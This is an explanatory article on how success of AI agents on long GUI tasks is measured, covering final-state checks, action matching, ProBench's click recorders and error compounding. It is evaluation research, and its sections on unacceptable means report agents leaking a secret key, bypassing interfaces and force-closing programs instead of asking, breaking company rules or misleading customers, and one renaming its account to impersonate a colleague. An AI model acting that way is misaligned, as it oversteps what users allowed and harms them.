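# Process-level and final-state success metrics for agents on long GUI tasks

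## GUI agents, long tasks and how success is usually counted

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It clicks, types and swipes, whereas an ordinary program would call another program directly. A user can describe a task in plain words, such as putting a meeting in a calendar or copying figures from a receipt into a spreadsheet. Measuring how well an agent does these tasks is difficult because most of them can be done correctly in more than one way, and much of what the software stores never appears on the screen.

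Most benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail based on its final state. Process-level metrics also use evidence from earlier in the attempt.

### One run, step by step

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2025) contains 116 tasks across 20 Android apps. In one task, the agent must text a given message to a given phone number. The agent receives this instruction with a screenshot and often the accessibility tree, the structured list of interface elements that an operating system exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. The agent responds with one action, such as tapping at some coordinates, typing text, scrolling or pressing the back button. The emulated phone carries out the action, and the agent receives a screenshot of the new screen.

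The loop repeats until the agent sends a "status" action declaring the task complete or impossible, or until it reaches its step limit. AndroidWorld usually sets this limit at twice the number of steps a person needed.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a chain of decisions while seeing only part of the situation. At step t the device is in state s_t, and the agent sees an observation o_t, typically the screenshot. It picks an action a_t based on the instruction, the current observation and the history of earlier observations and actions. The device then moves to state s_t+1. The reward is usually 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so intermediate steps earn no reward.

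A trajectory is the full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt. The environment state is everything the device or site holds at a given moment, including files and records that the screen does not show. For example, if the agent sends a text message and returns to the home screen, the last screenshot shows wallpaper and icons, while the phone's message database holds the new message. A checkpoint is a separately checked condition that counts towards completing the task, such as whether the message went to the right number.

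Task length varies widely. The phone recordings that researchers used in 2023 averaged six or seven steps, while some newer desktop tasks take hundreds. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can never repair a mistake, would finish about 60% of ten-step tasks but only 0.6% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents do repair some of their mistakes, so these estimates are too low, but they show how much success on long tasks depends on the ability to repair mistakes.

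### Checking the final state

A final-state check measures success using only the last screen or the last environment state. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), a smartphone benchmark of 340 tasks, notes that the many correct routes through a task usually end in the same final state. A final-state check therefore cannot penalize an agent for taking an unusual route.

One way to check success is to run code that reads the environment state. For the text message, AndroidWorld's code searches the messaging database for an entry with the right phone number and wording. For a calendar task, it looks for an event with the right details. The code accesses files, databases and settings through the Android Debug Bridge, a standard developer tool. Some tasks, such as setting a timer without starting it, leave no convenient record, so the code reads the interface elements on the screen instead.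 These checks require a known starting state, so before each task the software resets the phone's clock to the same minute in October 2023 and prepares the app data.

Such checks are accurate but take a lot of work to write. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.9% agreement between AndroidWorld's results and those of human judges. It also counts 17,458 lines of checking code, about 150 per task. The method works only with apps whose data the code can access. AndroidWorld uses only open-source and system apps that need no login, which excludes most of the shopping, travel and banking apps that people would want help with.

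The other way is to show the last screenshot to a model judge, a language or vision-language model that decides whether the agent did the task. This needs no task-specific code and works on any app that can be captured in a screenshot. But the judge can be wrong, and it can't check anything the screenshot doesn't show. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared four model judges on recorded runs and found that they were 88 to 94% accurate on AndroidWorld and 75 to 83% accurate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. All four were limited by what the recordings had kept, and a single screenshot gives a judge even less information.

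Whoever checks, the usual score is binary success: 1 if the agent did the whole task and 0 otherwise. The average over all tasks is the success rate. The best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested on AndroidWorld had a success rate of 30.6%, against 80% for people. (That was with a 2024 model, and the figure has only historical interest now.)

Success rates are also noisy. AndroidWorld fills in names, dates and amounts at random, and when Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent with three different random seeds, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. With 116 tasks and a true rate near 30%, the standard error from sampling alone is about four percentage points. If two agents are run once each, a gap of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

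### Matching actions against a recording

An older measure uses recordings instead of a working phone. For *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 715,142 recordings of people carrying out instructions on Android devices. To test a model, the evaluator shows it one recorded screenshot, asks for the next action, and compares the answer with what the person did. The evaluator then shows the next recorded screenshot, whatever the model answered.

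Two actions match only if they are of the same type. Two taps match if they fall within 14% of the screen distance of each other, or if both land in the same detected element after the evaluator has enlarged its box to 240% of its original size. Two scrolls match if they run along the same axis, so a scroll up matches a scroll down. The evaluator reports the share of steps that matched, and sometimes also the complete match, which counts a task only if every step matched. Rawles and colleagues acknowledged that the method was cheaper and reproducible "at the expense of accuracy".

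The tap rule is very loose. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, the 14% threshold allows an error of about 150 pixels in any direction. A keyboard row holds ten letters, so a tap one key to the side would pass. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) still uses 14% of screen width to score how well a model locates its target, but it counts a step as successful only if the tap lands inside the target element.

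In 2024 Chen and colleagues tested four models that had earned high matching scores in earlier papers on live emulated phones. Auto-UI and DigiRL each completed 1.0% of 300 single-app tasks, CogAgent 2.7% and OdysseyAgent 3.7%. Agents that wrapped the general-purpose model GPT-4o in a step-by-step procedure completed between 25.7% and 54.4% of the same tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the four models' low success rates to training on fixed screens, the 14% tolerance, and an inability to recover from mistaken actions.

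The result is striking, but it cannot by itself convict the measure. The high matching scores came from other papers and other tasks, so some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar apps. Im and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment. They took one agent and one set of AndroidWorld tasks and scored the agent in several ways:

| How the agent was scored | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen screens, one recorded action accepted per step | 16.2% |
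| Frozen screens, several valid actions accepted per step | 34.0% |
| Live, with AndroidWorld's code checks | 30.6% |
| Live, with human judges | 32.3% |

Here the single recorded path makes the agent look half as good as it was, because screens usually offer more than one sensible action. Im and colleagues' annotators found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step, but scoring against a single recording credits only one. For example, an app's back arrow and the phone's back button often do the same thing, but the matching rule counts one of them as an error because they are in different places.

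When agents are tested on recorded screens, the average score over steps can overstate their ability, since a model can match most steps and still finish almost no tasks. A stricter score counts a task as a success only if every step matches the recording, which can understate ability because one harmless deviation fails the task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls this stricter score a lower bound on true success, and cites an agent whose score rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it live. *UItron* (2025) likewise reports higher scores live than offline for the same models on Chinese apps.

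The single-path score is not strictly a lower bound. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens in Im and colleagues' experiment, it was 29.2%, while the human judges' figure was 17.4%. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that the recorded route tends to be the shortest one and the evaluator puts the agent back on it after every step.

The more serious fault is that the agent always sees an error-free history, and accepting more actions per step does not fix this. MobiBench accepts several actions, but after each step it rewrites the history as if the agent had taken the default one. An agent that opens the wrong menu is never shown that menu, so the test cannot measure whether it would notice the mistake and go back. This may not matter much on a five-step task, but over a hundred steps an agent is almost certain to make a mistake.

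Yang and colleagues make the dependence on length precise. Let M be the share of steps on which the agent matches the recording, and η the share on which it picks a valid action that earns no credit. Let H be the number of steps, and C the largest factor by which the agent visits any screen more often than the recordings do. If every failed run contains at least one invalid action, the live success rate J satisfies

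J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

The bound adds up the chances of a wrong action over all the steps. In the best case, with C = 1 and η = 0, a matching score M of 95% guarantees at least 50% success on ten-step tasks but guarantees nothing on twenty-step tasks. For a hundred steps, M would have to exceed 99% to guarantee a success rate above zero. The bound also holds only while the agent stays on screens that occur in the recordings, and a first mistake may well take it off them.

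Offline scores can still be correlated with live success, even though they don't guarantee it. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.76 between offline and live scores across saved versions of their own models. The correlation was 0.89 for models whose training penalised drifting far from their starting behaviour, and 0.63 for models trained without that penalty. *OpenCUA* (2025), whose offline test accepts several actions per step, also found a clear positive relationship when the live test allowed only 15 steps, which it attributes to agents having little room to recover from mistakes. Action matching remains a reasonable and convenient way to track one model through training on short tasks, but for long tasks it is arguably a different test from live success.

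### When, how finely and by whom

Evaluating an agent involves three decisions: when to collect evidence (at the end or throughout), how finely to score it (pass or fail, or a partial score between 0 and 1), and who or what checks it (code, a model or a person). People often treat these as a single choice between "outcome" and "process" evaluation, but any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the others.

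In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must write a note and then send its contents by text message. The code checks whether the note and the message exist and averages the two results, so an agent that manages only the note gets 0.5. This score gives partial credit using only evidence from the end of the run.

*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits most of its 138 phone tasks into sub-goals and checks each one against the interface elements on screen during the run. For example, to add John to the contacts with a given number, the agent must enter the name, enter the number and save. The final page may list only "John", so checking that page alone could pass a contact with the wrong number. Although the evidence comes from the whole run, the task counts as a success only if the agent meets every sub-goal.

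| Measure | Evidence from | Score for one task | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, text message (Rawles and colleagues) | End | Pass or fail | Code |
| AndroidWorld, note and message | End | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Code |
| AndroidLab, sub-goals (Xu and colleagues) | Throughout | Pass or fail | Code |
| Android in the Wild (Rawles and colleagues) | Every frozen step | Share of steps matched | Code, against a human recording |
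| MobiBench's human judges (Im and colleagues) | Throughout | Pass or fail | People |

Confusing how finely to score a run with what evidence to score it on leads to arguments that do not fully support their conclusions. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects to judging by the final page because two failed attempts may have made very different amounts of progress. That is a good reason for a finer score but a weaker reason for watching the whole run, since AndroidWorld's half-credit for the note separates two such failures from the end state alone. The contact with the wrong number is the better argument for using evidence from during the run, because the last page does not show the fact that determines whether the agent succeeded.

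## What the end state and a pass-or-fail score leave out

A pass-or-fail check of the final state loses information in two ways. It ignores everything before the end of the run, which may include the only evidence of whether the agent did what the user asked. It also reduces the final state to a 1 or a 0, so all failures get the same score.

### Different runs with the same ending

*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 phone tasks, gives the example "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse". In one run, the agent searches for wireless mice, sorts the results by price from low to high and buys the first. In another, it skips the sorting and buys one more or less at random. Both runs end on a purchase confirmation screen showing a wireless mouse, so an evaluator who sees only that screen will pass both.

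Let τ be a trajectory and e(τ) the part of its end state that the evaluator reads. The verdict is a function g of e(τ), so two trajectories with e(τ₁) = e(τ₂) get the same verdict. If only one of them did what the user asked, the verdict is wrong for one of the two. This holds whether the evaluator is a program, a model or a careful person, because none of them has the information that distinguishes the trajectories. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes judging only the last screen as an approximation of judging the whole trajectory, and one that gets worse as trajectories get longer.

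How much this matters depends on what the evaluator reads. Suppose the cheapest mouse costs $9, and an agent that sorts by price buys it. An agent that doesn't sort might buy a $14 mouse, or it might find the $9 one by chance. The table shows whether an evaluator could tell each of these unsorted runs from the run that sorted by price.

| What the evaluator reads | Unsorted run, $14 mouse | Unsorted run, $9 mouse |
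|---|---|---|
| Confirmation screen without a price | No | No |
| Order record | Yes, but not which price was the lowest | No |
| Order record and every price on offer at the time | Yes | No |
| Whole trajectory | Yes | Yes |

An order database could therefore show that the agent bought a more expensive mouse, which a screenshot may not. Only the lucky purchase takes evidence from earlier in the run to detect, and it is debatable whether that run should fail, since the user asked for the cheapest mouse and got it. The luck still matters for predicting how the agent will do next time, because an agent that picks at random will usually pick wrong.

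Yang and colleagues treat sorting as a crucial step, but an agent could also complete the task by scrolling through every listing and comparing them. So sorting is better seen as evidence that the agent looked for the lowest price. In practice, though, scrolling may be a bad sign. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, for the cheapest goggles, it scrolled through the page without sorting and wrongly concluded that it had found them.

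The mouse example therefore mainly shows the limits of screenshots. An instruction about how to do the task, such as "check with me before you pay", more clearly shows the limits of end states in general, because the order record will be the same whether or not the agent asked.

Checking more of the end state can still help a lot. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, where code checks the site's own records to confirm that an order exists instead of relying on the confirmation page. *VeriCUA* argues that model judges should inspect the environment too, and *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a test of this on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Letting the judge run read-only commands in the environment raised its accuracy from 84.7% to 92.9%, cutting its error rate by about half.

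Code can also check too little of the end state. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a set of 108 long desktop tasks, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the code checks only the places along the route, an agent can pass with a driving route, even though the mode of travel is part of the end state.

### Correct results that fail

The opposite error occurs when the agent has finished the task but the evaluator can't detect the result. *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 tasks in 20 widely used phone apps, describes one way this happens. Its code usually checks the final screen's interface listing for certain elements. A pop-up that appears after the agent finishes can cover those elements, causing the code to report a failure.

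Here too, the information exists, but the code doesn't check it. The app may have saved the change, and an earlier screenshot may show it clearly. An evaluator could avoid the error by reading the app's data or checking the previous few screenshots.

Other false failures come from criteria that are too narrow, and looking back would not help with those. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were vague, and that nobody could reproduce some of the tasks exactly. After the team fixed these faults and used a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from fixing the grading alone.

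False passes and false failures also partly cancel in an average. Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks, but the evaluator wrongly fails five of those and wrongly passes five others. The measured success rate is still 30%, although ten verdicts are wrong. An accurate success rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, and training an agent on those verdicts will reward some failed runs.

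### One score for every failure

Even an evaluator with perfect evidence loses detail by recording only a pass or a fail. An agent that completes everything except a final check gets a 0, just like one that misses its first click. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in ProBench. The score also omits the cause of the failure, which would affect how a developer responds. Rosset and colleagues distinguish mistakes the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, from obstacles it couldn't control, such as a product being out of stock or a site requiring a login the user never supplied.

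The loss grows with task length because small error rates compound. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step independently succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Success falls to a given rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded up.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 300 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
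|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 0.01% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 0.2% | 35 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks that each take 300 steps, and one gets 97% of steps right while the other gets 98%. The second agent makes a third fewer mistakes, and its first mistake comes at step 50 on average, compared with step 33 for the other. But if any mistake fails the task, the first agent would pass about 0.01 of the 100 tasks on average, and the second about 0.2. Most of the time both would score zero, and the benchmark would show no difference between them.

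At higher reliability, the same score exaggerates differences. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the success rate over 300 steps from 5% to 74%. A developer who watched only the success rate would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden jump, even if the agent improved steadily.

A failed run could also have gone wrong at almost any step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 15% of its failed 100-step runs would have their first mistake in the first ten steps, and about 6% in the last ten. The runs that went wrong early may have achieved very little, while those that went wrong late had nearly finished.

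### Why the simple calculation is wrong

Real steps are not independent, and one mistake does not always ruin a task, so the calculation is best used as a baseline. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends that evaluators calculate the expected success rate from shorter pieces of the task before running the whole task, and then compare the expected rate with the actual one. A large drop alone doesn't show that long tasks pose any special difficulty. The paper cites an agent that scored 93.2% on separate pieces of work on the software library scikit-learn but 21.1% when it worked through them continuously. Independent failures alone would produce that drop over about 22 pieces.

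The baseline fails partly because agents can recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of passing beyond repair. Without recovery, the chance that the run is clean after 100 steps is about 5%, as in the 97% row above. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that chance rises to about 60%. The numbers are made up, but they show that two agents with the same error rate can have very different success rates.

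How often agents recover from errors varies, and some rarely do. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured this for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks where agents call programs directly instead of using a screen. Errors occurred in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and the model recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps. In *OSWorld 2.0*, which tests much stronger models on graphical interfaces, recovery and repair took up less than 7% of the agents' activity.

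Errors also cluster, partly because an agent's earlier mistakes can cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a table of words and numbers and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They planted wrong totals among each model's earlier answers and found that the more they planted, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents than it did for many 2025 models.

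Errors still appear to cluster in newer data. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, in which a departure from the usual sequence of calls made another departure on the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely, with the model and task held fixed. They caution that much of the other evidence is weaker, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, which can look like one error causing another.

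Differences between tasks also cause failures to cluster, which can raise success above the baseline. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are in familiar apps, where it is 99.9% reliable per step, and half are in unfamiliar apps, where it is 98% reliable. Its average reliability is 98.95%, which predicts 35% success over 100 steps. Its actual success rate would be about 52%, because the failures are concentrated in the unfamiliar apps.

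*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked tasks, which they carry out by calling programs. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately, which predicts a 35% success rate for full chains, but it completed 72.7% of them. One likely reason is that a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones. The grading also contributed, because the code checks only the last task's result and the earlier results that later tasks depend on. Some early failures therefore never count, which may make the agent look more resilient than it is.

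*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. With that pattern, a pass-or-fail score would lose less detail than the independent-steps model suggests, but GUI tasks don't seem to fit it fully. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit.

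### Success by unacceptable means

An agent can also reach the right end state in a way that the user would never have agreed to. For some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, XLANG Lab added automatic checks for harmful side effects, such as exposing a password, damaging the user's documents or weakening security settings. These checks are separate from the completion score. In one case, an agent published a project as instructed but included a secret key stored in the project's files. In another, an agent noticed that the disk was almost full and filled it anyway.

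The lab also audited 216 trajectories, 108 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 30 of them, about 14%, the agent extracted application data that the interface does not show to users. In 72, or 33%, it bypassed the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing a program to close. The two models extracted hidden data about equally often, but Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in 45 trajectories and GPT-5.5 in 27. According to the lab, agents tended to do this when they met an obstacle, where a careful human assistant might have stopped to ask.

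These counts mix serious and fairly harmless behaviour. A user may not mind an agent taking a technical shortcut to fill in a spreadsheet, but would probably mind if it repeatedly shut down a program and ignored warnings about recovering a document. The counts also don't show how many of the passing runs involved such behaviour. The two models completed only 13–18% of the tasks, so more than half of the runs that bypassed the interface must have failed.

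Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, directly measured how many passing runs contained violations, though for customer-service agents that call programs and don't use a screen. They took runs that the benchmark τ-bench had counted as successes and asked a model judge whether the agent had followed the company's rules, told the customer the truth and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. Excluding those runs changed the ranking of the three models.

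The upper figure reflects a strict standard, under which one unanswered question could disqualify a run. When Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand, they also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring. The range supports the claim that tainted passes are common in this setting better than it supports any exact rate, and it may not apply to GUI tasks.

A more thorough final-state check could catch some of these problems, since the exposed key is still in the published project and the disk is still full. But in Cao and colleagues' formal description of an agent's actions, only "write" actions change the stored data. Reading information and talking to the user do not, so code that inspects only that data cannot detect that the agent read something private or gave the customer false information.

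Failed runs can also do damage that a score of 0 doesn't record. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never restored the account name. An agent that gave up at the start would have received the same score but left the company's records intact.

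### The case for checking only the end

Still, there are good reasons to judge an agent by its results. For many tasks, any route is acceptable. If a user asks for their current balance in the payment app Alipay, it doesn't matter which menus the agent opened, and ProBench itself judges such tasks by the last screen alone. People also delegate tasks because they want finished work, so an agent that works carefully but fails to book a flight hasn't given the user what they wanted.

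Checks on an agent's steps can easily penalize good solutions. Anthropic warns against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Chai and colleagues had the same difficulty when writing code for A3. If an agent opens the wrong page and then returns, conditions on its action history may fail it even though it finished the task. The same problem roughly halved the agent's score in Im and colleagues' experiment.

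Final-state checks reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide in advance which end states count as success. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. Whether this was good service or an abuse of the rules depends on whose interests the agent is meant to serve, which can't be determined from a record of its actions.

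The defence is strongest where the user cares only about the result and the evaluator can read all of it, but it does not extend to side effects. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who wants a restaurant table will usually accept a different booking site, but that a user who wanted only a product will not accept an added warranty. An evaluator can respect both preferences by allowing any route and checking separately for actions that nobody requested. For the wireless mouse, it would accept any thorough search for the lowest price, with or without sorting, and fail an agent that also put a keyboard in the basket.

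## Recording the actions so that a judge can check them

An evaluator can't tell a careful search from a lucky guess without knowing what the agent did before the last screen. A raw list of actions doesn't help much, because an entry such as Click(388, 240) gives the position of a click but not what was clicked. ProBench (Yang et al., AAAI, March 2026) turns each click into a short phrase such as "Click Start your search". A model judge then reads these phrases with the final screenshot.

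### State-related and process-related tasks

ProBench covers 34 widely used phone apps, 14 in English and 20 in Chinese. Yang and colleagues started from SPA-Bench's list of apps and dropped those that block automated users, along with English apps that don't run on an emulated phone. They wrote a few tasks for each app by hand, used the language model Qwen3 to generate more, and then filtered and edited the results. The agent has up to 15 steps for each task and must stay inside one app. It can click, swipe, type, press enter, go back, wait or declare the task complete. Before each run the researchers clear the app's history so that earlier searches can't help the agent.

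ProBench has 149 state-related tasks and 68 process-related ones. In a state-related task, such as "Check the current screen timeout", the last screen holds all the evidence a judge needs. The agent succeeds if it ends on a screen showing the timeout, however it got there. In a process-related task, such as "Find the highest-rated sushi restaurant in Tokyo and check its full menu", some of the evidence comes earlier. A menu on the screen doesn't show that the restaurant is in Tokyo or that it has the highest rating, so the judge also has to check how the agent searched and sorted.

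The boundary between process-related and state-related tasks is unclear, partly because apps differ in what they keep on screen. "Search for WhatsApp and sort the reviews by most recent" counts as process-related, while "Filter museums in New York City by those offering free WiFi" counts as state-related, presumably because the app displays its active filters. Other cases are harder to explain. One state-related task asks the agent to sort restaurants by distance and open the reviews of the nearest American one, but a page of reviews doesn't show whether another American restaurant is closer. "Find a news article about artificial intelligence" is process-related, although an article on the screen would seem to be enough to show that the agent succeeded.

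### Turning clicks into text

ProBench has two recorders, and the evaluator chooses one. The Structure Description Converter works from the accessibility tree. After each click, the converter

1. finds the smallest clickable element that contains the clicked point;
2. copies that element's visible text and its content description, a label that developers write for screen readers;
3. if both are empty, takes the element's resource ID, which is the developers' internal name for it, and adds the labels of the elements inside it.

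The other recorder, the MLLM-based Summarizer, does not use the tree. It places the screenshots from before and after the click side by side, marks the clicked point, and asks a vision-language model to describe what the click did in a short phrase. If the two screens are the same, the model should answer "Invalid click".

In the process-related Airbnb task "Find apartments in New York City and filter with 3 bedrooms", the agent first clicks the search box on the home page. The smallest clickable element there has no text, description or resource ID, but it contains a label that reads "Start your search", so the converter writes "Click Start your search". The Summarizer describes the same click as "Click Search bar with Start Your Search". The agent's next input is typed, so it is already text and needs no recorder.

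The recorders can differ more on later clicks. The first row of the table comes from ProBench, and the others are invented examples of how the two methods would behave.

| Click | Converter | Summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Search box | "Click Start your search" | "Click Search bar with Start Your Search" |
| Filter icon with no label | "Click filter_icon", if the developers chose a helpful name | "Click the filter button" |
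| Plus sign beside "Bedrooms", third press | "Click plus", as for the first two presses | "Click plus to set bedrooms to 3" |
| "Show results", but the app doesn't respond | "Click Show results" | "Invalid click" |

The converter records what the agent clicked. It takes little compute and produces the same output every time, but it depends on labels that may be missing or misleading. The Summarizer records what changed after each click. It needs a model call for every click, up to 15 per run, and the model can misread the screens. For example, clicking into a search box may change the screen so little that the model labels the click invalid.

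For a process-related task, the judge receives the instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot. It is prompted to look for requirements that the screenshot can't show, such as sorting or filtering, and to pass the run only if the agent met all of them. For a state-related task, it receives only the instruction and the screenshot.

Both recorders describe only clicks. A swipe stays in the record as a movement between two points, and the judge never sees the screens in between. An agent that scrolls through every listing to compare prices therefore leaves much the same record as one that scrolls aimlessly. ProBench doesn't require a fixed sequence of steps, but in practice its record favours agents that use an app's sort and filter buttons over agents that reach the same answer by reading.

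### Agreement with people

Yang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the judge and the Summarizer. The counts in the last column match the published percentages if the team checked one run per task.

| Task type | Evidence for the judge | Agreement with people | Verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-related | Final screenshot | 96.0% | 143 of 149 |
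| Process-related | Final screenshot and converter's text | 89.7% | 61 of 68 |
| Process-related | Final screenshot and Summarizer's text | 94.1% | 64 of 68 |

The two recorders differ by only three tasks, which is weak evidence that the Summarizer is better. Suppose it corrected three of the converter's errors and introduced none of its own. If the recorders were equally good, three disagreements would still all favor the same recorder a quarter of the time.

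The main results use the converter, even though it had lower agreement. The paper gives no reason, but cost is a plausible one. Seven wrong verdicts out of 68 is a large error when the best agents pass only 19 process-related tasks. If all seven errors were in the same direction, an agent with a measured score of 28% could have a true score as low as 18% or as high as 38%.

High agreement is also easy to achieve when agents usually fail. A judge that rejected every process-related run would agree with ProBench's own verdicts on 72% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs and 97% of those by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for graphical interfaces. The 89.7% is therefore hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report whose runs people checked. It also doesn't report how many of the errors were false passes. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the agents tested, and nobody checked whether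 it judged its own runs more leniently.

### Scores and repeated actions

ProBench sorts runs into three outcomes. If the agent declares the task complete, the run is a success if the judge agrees and a failure if not. If the agent never declares the task complete, the run is uncompleted. To save time, the evaluator also stops any agent that gives the same action five times in a row and counts the run as uncompleted.

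Of the ten models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 40.1% overall, 45.6% on state-related tasks and 27.9% on process-related tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, came second with 36.9% overall, 40.9% on state-related tasks and the same 27.9% on process-related tasks. Agents did better in system and productivity apps than in social and lifestyle apps, where the screens change often and are crowded with unlabelled icons and pop-ups.

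The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct how many of the 217 runs ended in each way:

| Model | Success | Failure (wrongly declared complete) | Uncompleted: stopped for repeating | Uncompleted: out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 58 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80 | 39 | 49 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36 | 14 | 112 | 55 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 19 | 4 | 85 | 109 |
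| GUI-R1-3B | 18 | 148 | 30 | 21 |
| InternVL3-8B | 11 | 84 | 95 | 27 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-R1-3B have almost the same success rate, but UI-TARS hardly ever declares a task complete, while GUI-R1 usually does so wrongly.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the repetition with the Airbnb task. Qwen2.5-VL-72B set the filter to three bedrooms and applied it. It should then have declared the task complete, but it kept reopening the filter until the run failed. The researchers conclude that models take too little account of their previous actions.

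The test's design may cause some of the looping. The prompt limits the larger models to answering with only an action, so the history they get back apparently consists of entries like Click(963, 228). The judge can read that the agent clicked a filter, but the agent has to work this out from coordinates. Giving agents the recorder's phrases as their history would show how much of the looping comes from the models themselves.

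As described, the stopping rule makes no exception for scrolling, so it could stop an agent that repeats the same swipe five times to move down a long list. It would also fail to stop an agent that keeps switching between two screens.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of looping. Its benchmark, GraceBench, runs agents as ProBench does and keeps a budget of 15 actions, but adds a map of each app's screens and the actions that connect them. A model compares video of each step with the map and labels the step as on a valid route, off it, returning to it or making no progress. Across 3,718 runs by eleven models, about 65% of unsuccessful runs contained a loop, compared with 21–27% of successful ones, depending on how detailed the instructions were. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded on 63.9% of the tasks, so looping isn't limited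 to 2025 models.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that checking key steps, as ProBench does, misses what happens between them. In their data, 51% of successful runs contained a loop or a departure from the mapped routes. That figure probably includes some harmless behaviour, since a valid route missing from the map would count as a departure.

### Models that scored zero

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and UI-R1-E-3B all scored zero for task completion. UI-R1-E-3B never declares a task complete, so it scores zero even when it has done the task correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the other two models' scores to a poor ability to locate elements on the screen. In their example, Claude tried to click Airbnb's search box at (353, 155) and missed, which made it fail every Airbnb task.

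Another possible explanation for that click is that Claude's coordinates may not have been scaled to the full screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service shrinks large images before Claude processes them, and Claude's coordinates refer to the smaller image. On the standard tier, the longest side can be at most 1,568 pixels. Developers who send a larger screenshot must scale the coordinates back up. ProBench's paper describes a conversion for Gemini and InternVL3, which use a scale from 0 to 1,000, but mentions none for Claude.

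If the phone's screen was 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, a common size that fits the positions in the paper, the scaling factor would be 2,400 / 1,568, or about 1.53. Multiplying Claude's click by this factor gives (540, 237), the centre of the search box. The match is very close, so Claude's score of zero may well reflect a conversion error in the test, although one click can't prove that this caused every failure, and the current documentation may not describe how the service treated images in 2025. GPT-4o's score may have a different cause. The possible conversion error can be detected from the recorded click, but not from the success rate alone.

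### What the gap between task types can show

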